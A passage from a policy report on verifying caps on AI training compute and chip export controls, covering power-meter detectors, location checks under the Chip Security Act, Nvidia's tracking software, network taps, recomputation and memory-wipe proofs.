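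The pace of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links clog, so a search for one fixed frequency loses track of it. The detector therefore cuts the power record into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the best path from frame to frame, adding points for strong frequencies and subtracting points for every jump in frequency. A training run scores high because it leaves a continuous line across the frames, whereas no path scores well in the scattered noise from inference.

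In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the windows that contained only permitted work. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Billing data is therefore unsuitable. A government could write these meter requirements into a purchase order now.

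Varying the amount of work in each training step very widely was the only one of eight disguises that often defeated the detector. In its strongest form, it hid 73% of five-minute windows, but over a whole day the detector still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise also required 93% more computation.

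These results are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre, which Kimpson and colleagues had no real measurements to check against. They also did not test a disguise they describe, in which batteries between the meter and the chips charge and discharge with every training step so that the meter shows a steady power draw. Some operators may install such equipment anyway, to protect the grid.

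A more accurate training detector would still not be enough to verify a cap on training. A cap of 10²⁷ operations permits every smaller run, and the companies that matter most train models all the time, so detecting training at their sites does not show that they broke the cap. Detectors of this kind are useful where the operator has declared that a site does only inference. At other sites, the verifier has to know how much training took place.

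### How much computation a power reading can conceal

Total energy use is not enough to determine how many operations a chip has performed, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the clock speed and even the values that the chip multiplies. The operator chooses all of these. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work this leaves room for.

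The verifier knows what work the operator declared and must accept any energy reading that honest work could explain. A cheat does the declared work in the cheapest way, and spends the energy saved on hidden work. Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, cannot exceed the smaller of two limits:

- energy: *h* × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ (lowest energy per hidden operation) + slack from idle power
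- time: (1 − *h*) × (speed of the hidden format ÷ speed of the declared format).

In the worst case, a power reading on an Nvidia A100 cannot exclude hidden work greater than everything the machine could have done in the declared format. Declared 16-bit operations use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, while hidden 8-bit operations use as little as 0.51 and run twice as fast. Slack from idle power could cover further hidden operations equal to about 26% of the machine's full 16-bit capacity. Hidden work is limited both by the energy that declared work might not have used and by the time it leaves free. The two limits meet when declared work uses 42% of capacity, where both allow hidden operations equal to 1.16 times the full 16-bit capacity.

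That is a ceiling, and a real cheat may not reach it. Kimpson and colleagues also ran actual schedules that used the same energy as honest ones and hid up to 0.41 of capacity. If the 50,000 chips in the earlier example did the same, they could perform 10²⁶ hidden operations in about 56 days, roughly as long as open training would take. This comparison overstates what a cheat could do, because 8-bit integers are a poor format for training a frontier model. When hidden work has to use the 16-bit format, the ceiling falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

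The ceiling falls to 0.059 if the verifier can also rerun the declared work, observe the clock speed and make further assumptions about the hidden work and idle power. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock speed. Even 0.059 would be too loose for a site as large as Colossus 2, because a run that reached the cap would need only about 5% of the site's capacity for a year.

### What inspections add to meters

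A measure that is available now may still not reveal the violation a government is worried about. Utility data are available now and may be enough to find a 100-megawatt site that a company failed to declare, but they are not enough to show that a declared site of that size stayed under a cap.

Combining measures can make up some of the difference. An inspector who counts the chips and notes their model replaces two of the guesses in the power calculation with facts. The inspector can also trace the cables to confirm that no generator or second supply line bypasses the meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing another meter between any batteries and the chips, where the batteries have not yet smoothed the load.

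Inspectors can also make the meter's readings easier to interpret by recording the current that a chip draws during each kind of declared work. A monitor can then flag anything that looks different, without needing examples of forbidden training. Kimpson (2026) tested such a monitor on one H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time.

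The reference recording is the weak point, because the verifier makes it on the operator's own chip. If the operator slips some training into it, the monitor can come to treat training as normal. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training run completely. It raised no extra alarms on honest work, so nothing in its output would have warned the verifier. Inspectors therefore have to be present during the recording to make sure that the chip runs only what the operator declared. One visit is not enough, because a monitor with a reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors also need to return and run known training, disguised as well as a cheat would disguise it, to confirm that the monitor still detects it.

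At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 50,000 monitored chips would produce more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips trigger them together, as a large training run should, but nobody has yet tested this on a real cluster. Even a genuine alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, and the operator may have an innocent explanation. Nuclear inspectors treat such an anomaly as a reason to ask questions. To investigate, the verifier needs the right to send someone back to the site quickly, which the parties would have to negotiate before monitoring begins.

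## Checking where chips are through software

An inspector who counts 50,000 chips in January cannot know whether they are all still there in June. Software can check the chips' location over the internet between visits, without new equipment at the site. Most of the technology existed by 2025, but at the start of December 2026 no American law required anyone to use it. Location checks are therefore a good test of how much of a mechanism's lead time engineering takes up.

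### How a delay limits distance

The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it would work for a chip that belongs in Malaysia. The verifier keeps a "landmark" server at a known place in the region. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have guessed beforehand. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the new number shows that it did so only after the challenge arrived. The server then converts the time it waited into a maximum distance:

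greatest possible distance = speed of the signal × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. A verifier who wants a guarantee should use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, because a cheat might send the signal by radio, which is faster than fibre. That raises the limit to 1,500 km. If the server is in Singapore, either limit rules out mainland China, since even the island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away.

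The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight, and routers and signing take time. These delays make the location estimate less precise but not wrong. As a commentary in the Washington Examiner explains, an attacker can add delay but cannot remove it, so interference only enlarges the area where the chip might be. Using several servers can narrow that area, because the chip must lie within the limit each one measures. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and do not get through data centre walls.

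A chip's location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the same city within about a millisecond to prove that it was still in Vietnam. Signing the reply may take longer than that.

Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could load it onto an ordinary computer near the landmark server and have that computer answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by quirks in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, accepts that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that the checks would still deter smugglers, who would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips to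 fill a large data centre. That is a good argument about smugglers, but a state that had learned to extract one key could probably extract thousands.

### What a location check misses

A chip won't answer a challenge if it is idle in a warehouse, out for repair, or smuggled and kept off the internet by its owner. The verifier can't tell these cases apart from the missing response alone, so somebody has to decide how long a chip may go without responding and then look for it once that time has passed. If a million chips were subject to checks and one in a thousand failed to respond on a given day, somebody would have to account for 1,000 chips.

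Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, or for what. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that two-fifths of China's AI compute comes from rented overseas chips, all of which would pass a location check.

Under a cap on training, location checks would mainly help rule out hidden clusters, which takes far more precision than catching smugglers. To catch a smuggler, the verifier only has to know which country a chip is in. A state that wanted to break a cap could move chips from a declared site to a hidden one within its own borders, and a check accurate only to within 1,000 km would miss the move. The verifier would need a landmark server close to each declared site. In a rival state, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody moved the server or tampered with it, because the other government would control the territory.

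### Smuggling as the motive

The demand for location checks comes from export controls, not from any plan to cap training. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That many H100s could reach a cap of 10²⁷ operations in about two months. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it. Nvidia disputes the scale, and said in October 2026 that the known diversion was negligible compared with the capacity China already has.

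Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer how chips are usually smuggled into China. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips. The shell company then disappears, so export officials have nobody to question.

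Ordinary inspections can fail even when the company is still there. American prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that one intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). If the allegations are true, they are a strong argument for signed replies, because a replica has no key to sign with.

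Fortune (2025) relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of chips. American law enforcement has used such trackers for decades, so the method needed almost no development, but it covered only selected shipments already under investigation.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) on 8 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of House members introduced a companion bill a week later. As introduced, Cotton's bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips.

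The sponsors argued that the technology already existed. Reuters reported at the time that it did, though it was not widely used, and that Google tracked the chips in its own data centres, according to two people with direct knowledge. Google's example is only partly relevant, because a company tracking its own chips has no reason to deceive itself. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100s is better evidence, because it used the chip's ability to prove its identity. James Petrie, whose work on operating licences was discussed earlier, also says Nvidia's documentation indicates that its processors already contain the necessary key.

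Transformer reported low cost estimates from IAPS. The firmware update might cost less than a million dollars, and the scheme's 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS thought a systematic roll-out could take as little as six months. The H100 demonstration ran on servers rented from Google, so the verifier might not have to build its own.

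In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. That same month, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) showed the deadline extended from 180 days to one year. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the industry's complaints had some effect.

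In March 2026 the association went further and called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", a description that Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes with approval. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered in June, is the fullest recent version. It keeps the one-year deadline and adds two steps before it. The last column below shows when each deadline would fall if the same terms became law at the end of December 2026.

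| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to require | None | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Draft rule for public comment | None | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Requirement on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms, if suitable | Compulsory, within 2 more years | Optional, within 2 more years | December 2030 |

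These are upper limits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, urges Americans to press the Commerce Department to move much faster. But the department could do less than the sponsors first intended. The June text no longer requires software checks. It would allow regular audits, confirmation from a trusted company that it still controls the chips, signed replies to a landmark server, or anything else that gives the department enough confidence. The department could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and other export powers had not solved the problem.

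The case for choosing software became stronger in September 2026. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the options and found that signed replies were the cheapest. Infobae reported this based on an MIT Technology Review article that also judged signed replies the hardest to evade.

The Act's coverage would be narrow for a mechanism meant to support an international cap. It would apply to chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would not be covered until someone re-exported or transferred it. The June text exempts chips in the United States and does not cover chips that Chinese companies design and use in China. Huawei alone shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall.

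As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks, who said that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the Act in the final version, and that its text had changed very little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet published or passed the final version of this one, so the Act's deadlines could still change.

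Even if the rule were issued promptly, people would have to act on the results of the checks. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the government to need the equivalent of ten more full-time officials to write the regulations, process licence applications and look for unlicensed exporters, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. If a thousand chips a day stopped responding, ten people could not follow up on them all, so most of that work would fall to the exporters and their customers.

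### Nvidia's own software

While Congress debated the bill, Nvidia built a tool that does part of what the bill would require. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had shown the tool privately but not released it. The tool, which customers could choose to install, estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. It relied on confidential computing, the chip features that protect code and data from the machine's owner.

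The tool, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A program on the customer's servers collects readings such as temperature and power use and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool works with Hopper chips, which include the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Only the two newer generations get the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine, though the earlier demonstration suggests that an H100 could support such a check too.

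Nvidia marketed Fleet Intelligence as a tool for managing data centres, and most customers could choose not to use it. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler would decline to install it. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

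On 30 November Nvidia announced a wider rule that would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool to show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia said it would also visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is around half a percent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, and the chips covered are probably not the ones most likely to go missing.

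Nvidia did not say when the new rule would take effect or exactly how it would verify locations during an audit. The method affects how easily a customer could cheat. A dishonest customer may be able to alter readings from a program it runs itself, but if a trusted server times a signed reply from the chip, the customer cannot make a distant chip look close without stealing its key.

### The dispute over back doors

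In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. According to Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control a system.

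Tracking a chip and shutting it down are separate functions. A delay-based check gives the server the chip's rough distance, but not its exact position or the data it is processing. Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a chip off. Under the June amendment, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or any feature that would seriously weaken a chip's security. That is weaker than the explicit ban on back doors that the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, says the text contains.

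China also has some reason to fear that location checks would be the first part of a larger system. The original bill directed the Commerce Department to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips work. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for these checks from the think tank IAPS, says regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips check for a valid licence before they run.

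Some American critics also object on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features could create new weaknesses in the systems that depend on these chips. A program that only reads measurements is less dangerous than firmware that can change how the chip behaves, but either one gives attackers another target.

Another objection, which more engineering would not remove, is that customers may not accept tracking even if the software is perfectly secure. In 1998 Congress put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. A former congressman who voted for that law expects tracked chips to push customers towards Chinese suppliers in the same way, as he argues in the Townhall column. Huawei's growing sales give his warning some weight, although American export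 controls and Beijing's support for domestic chips also help explain them.

### How much of the delay was engineering

If the June deadlines remain unchanged, the requirement must apply by December 2027, almost 32 months after Cotton introduced the bill. Nvidia's software was generally available 12 months after the bill's introduction. The engineering and the legislation ran in parallel, and the legislation took longer, so finishing the software sooner would not have moved the deadline.

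The industry was probably right that the original deadline was too tight. If the bill had become law on the day Cotton introduced it, the 180-day deadline would have fallen in early November 2025. Nvidia was still showing its software in private then and didn't release it for another six months. A legal duty might have made the company work faster, but the rule would also have covered other chipmakers, which may have been further behind.

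The claim that tracking was "potentially infeasible" has held up less well. When the Semiconductor Industry Association made it in March 2026, Nvidia, its best-known member, had already demonstrated a version of tracking, which it released two months later. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly comply, though they put nothing in writing. His account deserves some caution because he sponsors the bill and Nvidia has not confirmed what he says, but Nvidia's own product supports it.

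Stronger evidence comes from November 2026, when Nvidia made the tool a condition of partnership in Southeast Asia and then announced that some cloud companies elsewhere would have to use it. The software had been available since May, but Nvidia was now willing to require it, at a time when Congress was about to question the company about how its chips had reached China.

Engineering thus explains little of the delay in deploying a basic check that would catch ordinary smugglers. A check that a government could rely on against a rival state still needs more engineering, including protecting the keys from physical attack, setting up landmark servers that both sides trust, and measuring how often chips that are where they should be fail to respond. Nobody has published results from a large deployment, which supports the industry's objection that the method is untested at scale.

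A requirement that arrives in December 2027 would fit Scher and Thiergart's forecast of two to four years, counted from the bill's introduction. But they assumed strong political will, which would have removed most of the delay that actually occurred, so their forecast would be roughly right for the wrong reason. IAPS's six-month estimate is untested, because no government has yet ordered a roll-out and timed it.

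## Monitoring devices added to existing data centres

A data centre's operator has to send instructions in and get results out through its cables. A network tap on those cables can record this traffic in a form that the operator cannot later change, and a verifier can then check the record by rerunning samples of the work. This gives better evidence than a location check, which can show where a chip is, or a power meter, which can show that it is busy, because neither shows what the chip computed.

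Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines these two ideas in a design for existing data centres. MIRI published it as a working draft in July 2026, and Cankaya invites specialists to find its mistakes.

### How the record and the checks work

When a customer asks a chatbot a question, the question enters the data centre through an optical fibre, the chips compute an answer, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on the fibre turns the passing data into hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash.

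The tap sends the verifier only the hashes. A splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap is leaking nothing else. A timestamp from the tap could carry a hidden message in its last digits, so the operator and verifier each record the hashes' arrival times themselves.

The operator keeps the data and a list of which hashes belong to which job. Storage is affordable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a site with 100,000 chips serving customers would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million.

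Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must deliver the matching data to an isolated facility inside the data centre. Computers there check that the data match the recorded hashes, rerun the job with the declared model and compare the results. Software then checks whether the agreement allowed the job. Only a short verdict, in a format both sides agreed beforehand, leaves the facility.

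An operator who cannot produce data that match a hash fails the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or the equipment may have made an error. If the facility's computers get different results from one another, they release nothing and the two sides investigate.

### Why a retrofit does not wait for new chips

The design treats the AI chips as untrusted, so it can work with chips already in use. New chips take years to reach data centres, and rival states would struggle to prove to each other that a complex processor contains no hidden flaw. Manufacturers might eventually build similar monitors into their servers, but the external version does not depend on this.

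Most of the parts for a retrofit are already on sale. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt exchange, where regulators demand complete records. Cankaya wants the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

Cankaya also requires that deployment take weeks or months rather than years. This is a criterion for choosing between designs, not a forecast based on an engineering plan. A government could meet that timeline only if somebody had built and tested the system before the decision to install it.

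### How small a sample can be

Rerunning everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose the verifier checks 0.1% of all records and a violation spans 5,000 of them. Each of those records has a 99.9% chance of escaping selection. The chance that the verifier selects at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

If the violation spans only 500 records, the chance falls to 39%.

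A larger data centre does not need a larger sample. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks that find no false records give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of all the records are false. A cap on training might need even fewer checks. If a run at Colossus 2 broke a cap of 10²⁷ operations and produced 5% of the site's records, in line with its share of yearly capacity, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of those records.

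These figures depend most on whether the taps capture every record. If 4,000 of the 5,000 records bypassed the taps, the chance of detection would drop from 99.3% to 63%. If all 5,000 did, the chance would be zero, no matter how many checks the verifier ran. This is a serious problem for training, because a run can occupy thousands of chips for months and send almost nothing out of the building until the model is finished.

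Each check must also be reliable, because a disguise that got past one check would probably get past all of them, and more checks would not help. If checks instead missed violations half the time at random, the chance of detection would still be 92%. The operator must be unable to predict which records the verifier will choose, so the hashes have to come first.

Honest mistakes can also cause checks to fail. A site that produced ten million records a day would face 10,000 checks a day. If software errors caused one check in a thousand to fail, the verifier would have to explain ten false alarms every day.

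### Taps on outside links and taps between chips

Where technicians place the taps determines whether they capture everything. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares the possible placements, using groups of 256 Nvidia chips as the unit. The costs below are for materials only.

| Position of the taps | Data rate per 256 chips | Share of the data centre's cost | What they record | Worldwide installation |
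| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links to the outside world | Under 1 gigabit a second | Under 0.01% | Requests, answers and files going in or out | First |
| Links to storage | About 3 terabits a second | 0.3% to 0.5% | Which models and data the chips load, and what they save | Months if urgent, otherwise perhaps a year |
| Optical links between chips | Up to about 205 terabits a second | 0.2% to 1.5% | Samples of the numbers that chips exchange | Several years, or less if urgent |

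Outside links carry so little data because text is compact. Cankaya uses published figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to estimate that 256 chips can produce 385,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At 250 bytes per token, including packaging, that is about 0.77 gigabits a second. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would send out roughly 600 gigabits a second.

Cankaya had no measurements of a real data centre's outside traffic, so this estimate could be far too low. But even at 100 times the estimate, parts for the taps would cost only about $885,000, at a data centre that cost about $9.3 billion. Physical security to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps would cost extra.

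An operator could also hide messages inside permitted traffic, for instance in the timing of packets or in spare header fields. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly. Building a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. When the paper appeared in April 2026, the gateway had run only as a simulation.

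Taps between chips could monitor training more directly, because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results. That traffic is too large to store in full, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every optical link and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recording device. The verifier might see only 0.01% of the traffic, but the operator could not tell which part.

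The splitters take 5% to 10% of the light, and some links have little light to spare. Cankaya expects even a small loss to make links fail measurably more often, and a brief failure can interrupt a large training run. Some data centres also use a type of fibre that is impractical to tap. Replacing the equipment at the ends of those fibres would cost about 1% of the data centre's price, compared with 0.1% if the owner had ordered suitable equipment at the start.

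Copper cables, which connect the chips inside many racks, are even harder to tap because the tap has to read and resend an electrical signal instead of splitting off some light. Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could begin, and the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters would have to cooperate.

The copper links matter more when the cap is low. Cankaya warns that a planned 576-chip rack could train a model that counts as frontier today. But to reach 10²⁷ operations in a year, the rack would need the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, so each of its chips would have to match nearly 140 H100s. A run that large has to spread across many racks, so its traffic crosses links that a verifier can tap. A run could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations, however, with so few chips that its traffic could stay entirely on copper.

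Google's chips present a similar problem at a larger scale, because a single pod can connect more than 9,000 of them through links that are hard to tap. If each chip were as fast as an H100, a pod could quickly exceed a cap of 10²⁵ operations but would take years to exceed one of 10²⁷.

Cankaya identifies optical switches and suitable transceivers, which send and receive light, as the scarcest parts. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 390 optical switches. Cankaya estimates that 390,600 would be needed worldwide to cover the 100 million H100-equivalents forecast to exist in 2027. Manufacturers made about 10,000 switches in 2023, and one forecast puts output above 50,000 in 2029. At 50,000 a year, making enough for the whole world would take nearly eight years. A later market forecast was about 40% higher, and production could grow faster if governments placed large orders.

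### Recomputation and the trusted cluster

Rerunning a job is a useful test only if honest work gives the same result each time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. A verifier who tolerates these small differences lets the operator hide information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that, in the worst case, a 200,000-chip site could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

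Exact recomputation would close this gap. The operator would have to record details such as the type of chip, the software version, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic exactly for a small language model with four billion weights, but the software still needs to be much faster.

Training is harder to verify by exact rerun than inference. In the comments on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a reader objected that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software would prevent an exact rerun. Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the state left by the previous one. A verifier could start from a saved copy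 of that state, but for a model with a trillion weights each copy can take up ten terabytes or more.

Cankaya suggests starting with checks on inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. That order makes sense technically, but it limits how much the retrofit can help verify a cap on training. At first, it could help confirm that certain sites do no training. The sites that train frontier models, where a developer is most likely to break the cap, would have to wait for the training checks.

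Another reader asked whether the design would rule out training one model across several data centres. Cankaya called this a tricky edge case, said larger sites would probably make such training unnecessary, and proposed sampling the links between sites if operators insisted on it. But evading a cap is another reason to split up training, so the verifier cannot assume that larger sites will end the practice.

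The trusted cluster, the facility that does the recomputation, has to satisfy two sides that do not trust each other's computers. Cankaya proposes building it from at least three small clusters from different suppliers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All three receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the facility only if they agree.

The fast AI chips in these clusters do not need to be trustworthy. A much simpler device gives them the job but withholds the answer the operator recorded, then compares the two answers itself. A compromised chip cannot fake a match because it does not have the recorded answer.

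Much of the facility has not yet been designed. Cankaya leaves open how to install the computers, supply them with power and load their software without creating a leak. The parties would also have to decide how many technical failures to accept, because the verifier's computer could reveal one bit of secret information each time it failed on purpose. Putting a facility in every data centre keeps the operator's data on site, but each additional facility adds a place where secrets could leak.

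Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, might one day replace the trusted cluster. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, a proof for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on one chip. At that speed, 100 chips out of 200,000 could check enough sampled requests in a day to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of all requests broke the rules. However, current proofs do not reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, and this estimate covers only inference.

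### Memory wiping

Taps cannot show what a chip keeps in its memory. A hidden training run has to store its partly trained model somewhere, so regularly wiping the memory and reloading only approved models would erase the run's progress, unless the operator could move the model elsewhere first.

The verifier needs proof that the memory was wiped. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the verifier sends a short starting number, and the server expands it through a long series of calculations until the results fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. That is long enough to look up a stored value but too short to recalculate a missing one, so the server can answer reliably only if the results have overwritten everything else in memory.

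Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, wiped a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and then measured how quickly a server with Nvidia H200 chips could do the calculations needed for a wipe. Scaling those results up to a tray of newer GB200 chips gave an estimate of 43 minutes per wipe, not counting disks. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of the tray's working time.

Including the disks raises the estimate to more than 24 hours, because the disk Amodo tested slowed to an average of 160 mebibytes a second and a GB200 system has about 15 terabytes to fill. Amodo plans to try writing to several disks at once and to study data centres that keep disks away from the chips.

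Amodo also has to find a way to wipe network switches, which have their own memory, and to shrink the operating software that must survive the wipe. The memory of every connected device has to be full at the same moment, or the operator could move hidden data from one device to another. Amodo has not yet demonstrated this across a data centre.

### Analog sensors and the walls around the system

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electric current, radio waves or sound. The power-based detectors described earlier use them to infer what the chips are doing, but Cankaya proposes using them to detect signals that leave the monitored equipment without passing through a tap. The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm.

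Such leaks are usually slow. The fastest radio leak among the laboratory demonstrations Cankaya reviewed carried about 1,000 bits a second over three metres. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a short instruction or an encryption key would take seconds. The trusted cluster handles the operator's secrets, so it needs much stricter protection than the rest of the site.

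Many parts are still missing, but they are ordinary ones. Filters that stop signals from travelling along power lines exist for military use, but manufacturers assemble and test them mostly by hand. Cankaya also calls for cheap enclosures that show tampering, and for tests of jammers that mask stray signals while still detecting them.

### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two pilots have begun to put parts of such systems together. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the one closer to Cankaya's design. This pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It checks inference with DiFR, a method that tolerates small numerical differences, so the rerun doesn't have to be exact. Amodo described the pilot as still under construction and gave no results.

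Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a startup, will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each while the servers continue to run their normal workloads. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded on them.

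The test design is the project's main strength. The institute chooses the attacks, Lucid does not see the plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. Among other things, the attackers will try to fake power readings, forge attestations and route traffic through hidden channels. To succeed, Lucid has to detect chips that move without permission and network traffic above an approved limit, fix all serious vulnerabilities found during the tests, and estimate computation from power use to within 10%.

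An error of 10% would be too large to verify a cap at a site as big as Colossus 2. Unlike Cankaya's design, Lucid's first system relies partly on attestation by the chips and records summaries of network traffic instead of fingerprinting all of it. Even if that system succeeded completely, the central parts of Cankaya's design would therefore remain untested, although Lucid also plans to develop recomputation for later attacks. If the 18 months began in the summer of 2026, they will end around the start of 2028.

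### From one rack to a full data centre

Lucid Computing acknowledges that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and proving that technicians installed each one correctly.

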